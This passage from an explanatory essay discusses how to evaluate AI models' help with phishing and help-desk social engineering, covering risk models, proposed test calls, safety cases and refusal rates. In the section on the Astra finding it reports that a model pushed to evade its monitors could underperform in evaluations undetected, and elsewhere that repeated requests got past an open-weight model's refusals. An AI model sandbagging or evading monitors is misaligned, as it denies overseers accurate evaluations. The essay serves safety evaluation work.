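3. **Test those steps.** They chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges that exercise the skills needed at the bottlenecks.
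4. **Estimate the savings.** The aim is a score for how much cheaper a model would make an attack.

The experts judged that weaponization, the preparation of the malicious package, took the most resources of any phase, at 36% on average. It was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Delivery took 8% and was a bottleneck in four. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. That result is far out of date, but the method still matters because it starts from whole attacks.

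Rodriguez and colleagues name three bottlenecks in phishing: gathering information about the target, making the malicious payload and delivering it. They don't list convincing the target as a bottleneck, though they expect AI to write more convincing emails. Phishing is also missing from their list of techniques that the challenges cover. Under delivery, that list includes technical attacks on websites and on communications between computers. The model could act only by typing commands, so it couldn't have phoned anyone.

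The way they measure cost may be part of the reason. A call to the payroll company's help desk takes a few minutes, so it would rarely account for 10% of the work, even if the rest of the theft depended on it. A better test for a bottleneck would also measure how often attackers fail at the step. The researchers say that evaluations should simulate users' behaviour where this is relevant, so adding a help desk to one of their network simulations would fit their method.

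### Putting probabilities on the steps

Counting failures is closer to what Murray and colleagues do in their risk models. For each ATT&CK step in an attack, they estimate the chance of success given that the attacker has completed the one before, and then multiply these chances together. The expected harm in a year is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

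One of their nine models describes an amateur who gets into a company's email by phishing and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 criminals each make 20 attempts a year. An employee gives up their login 10% of the time, the criminal then finds a suitable invoice 50% of the time, and the customer pays the altered version 20% of the time. Each attempt has a 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%, chance of success, so the 20,000 attempts lead to 200 frauds and, at $50,000 each, $10 million in losses.

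Now suppose AI lets each criminal make 40 attempts and raises the chance of getting the login to 15%. Each attempt's overall chance of success rises to 1.5%, resulting in 600 successful frauds and $30 million in losses. The harm triples because there are twice as many attempts and each is one and a half times as likely to work. Neither change involves an exploit, so a developer that tested only exploits would have missed both.

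Of the nine models, the phishing one shows the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025. This fits the evidence that AI makes adequate phishing emails very cheap, but doesn't independently confirm it. The estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five cybersecurity experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. Nine human experts made their own estimates for only one other model, a ransomware attack on a small business that begins with a flaw in a web application.

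The researchers compared estimates from human and simulated experts for the ransomware attack. The two groups mostly agreed on the chance of success at each step, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Developers can still use the structure behind them, and could replace some of the guesses with measured rates from phishing trials, at least for email.

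### Someone to answer the phone

There is no comparable measurement for a model that phones a help desk. An authorised exercise with real people and fake systems could provide one. A company's help-desk staff would agree to receive test calls at unannounced times over the next few months. The model would phone, posing as an employee who can't log in. If the worker agreed to a reset, the evaluators would give the model a login to a copy of the network filled with invented payroll data, and it would continue the attack there. The result would cover the call, the search of the network and any way that one made the other easier.

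Evaluators would need about 100 independent calls with no successes to be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 3% of the time. They would have to repeat the test for each important new model, and a result from one company might not hold at another. Murray and colleagues note that controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers are costly and sometimes infeasible. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state's best spies for an experiment.

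Consent creates another problem, because staff who know that test calls are coming will probably be more careful than usual. In the 2024 call trial, strong warnings cut disclosures by more than half. The model would then look less dangerous than it is, which would make an inability argument seem stronger than it should. Evaluators could partly correct for this by having experienced human callers phone the same staff. If the humans usually got a reset and the model never did, that would be some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

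The exercise also has to be fair to participants. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, and being fooled can be humiliating. They should be able to opt out, and their managers shouldn't see who was fooled. The AISI incident is a reason to let the model call only approved numbers, and to have a person listening who can end the call.

Simulated victims avoid most of these difficulties. Evaluators could add a help desk to a cyber range, where another AI model answers calls, follows a checklist and resets passwords on the simulated network. The agent being tested could read the staff directory, use it in a call and log in with the new password in one run. This test would be easy to repeat and could reveal combinations of technical and human steps that separate tests miss.

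Like Meta's tests with a model as the victim, this test wouldn't show how often real people would be deceived. Evaluators could run it with several kinds of worker and compare some of the results with a small human trial. At one extreme, the worker would reset any account for anyone who asked, which would make the range an assumed-breach test. A model that still failed would have failed for technical reasons.

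### The Astra finding

For OpenAI's best models, the inability argument failed before anyone ran such a test. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model lacks the ability, and on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level.

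Later in August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and that it now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI had also recently paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident. It restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the finding about Astra on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

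The evidence has become stronger since the first announcement. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers to its exploit-writing benchmark during training, so it built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. But Astra still can't do some technical tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest ones.

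Anthropic made a similar decision in April without a formal finding of this kind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking ability. Google's published finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less serious because the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

Astra also makes future findings of inability harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI doesn't suggest that Astra does this unprompted, and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Still, if Astra did badly on a persuasion test, evaluators would need some reason to think it had tried.

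### Whether cyber safeguards cover phishing

Once a developer can't claim that its model lacks an ability, it has to show that its safeguards stop people from using that ability. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. A script for a help desk call is neither an exploit nor a complete attack, but it could be part of one. OpenAI has made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations, so they may catch some of these scripts.

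None of OpenAI's four posts about Astra from August and September mentions phishing or social engineering. The closest is a remark in the safety overview that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage about browsing and workplace tasks that is separate from the cyber safeguards. Astra may well refuse many requests for phishing emails, but these posts don't report a refusal rate.

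OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but this figure can't fill the gap because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the requests involved deceiving people. The refusal rate also shouldn't be treated as the level of protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance that at least one did. This is only an illustration, since real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI may block the account before one succeeds.

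Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model could account for safeguards by multiplying the harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI model. They left this factor out because attackers could still get around the safeguards of even the best AI models. A developer would need separate factors for different kinds of help, since an AI model that refuses to write exploits may still write the help-desk script.

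If safeguards reliably stopped the model from helping intruders search networks, they would protect the payroll database however the intruder got in. But security testers also search networks, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks. Safeguards on network searches also wouldn't stop someone who talked a clerk into emailing the file, so help with deception would need separate safeguards.

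### Weaker models

Developers can still argue that weaker models are unable to carry out an attack, and for open-weight models they have little else to rely on. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that safeguards barely hindered the evaluators. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the evaluators repeated the request a few times.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. It had started inside an undefended network, so its failure is fairly good evidence that it couldn't have completed such a theft by itself in July 2026. The result is weaker evidence of what the model could do with a human partner. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack the technical skill for the next step or because they lose track of a long plan. If they lose track of the plan, a person with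 modest skills could help the model follow it.

AISI also warns against using these tests to draw conclusions about non-cyber abilities. Much smaller models have written phishing emails that worked on real employees. A developer could therefore claim at most that a model like GLM-5.2 can't do the technical work that follows a successful deception. That claim would cover the theft of the payroll database from the company's systems, but not a false invoice.

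The claim would also go out of date quickly. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber, and Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If the gap held, an open-weight model that could do the same would have appeared between August and November. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump, so a developer would have to rerun the test.
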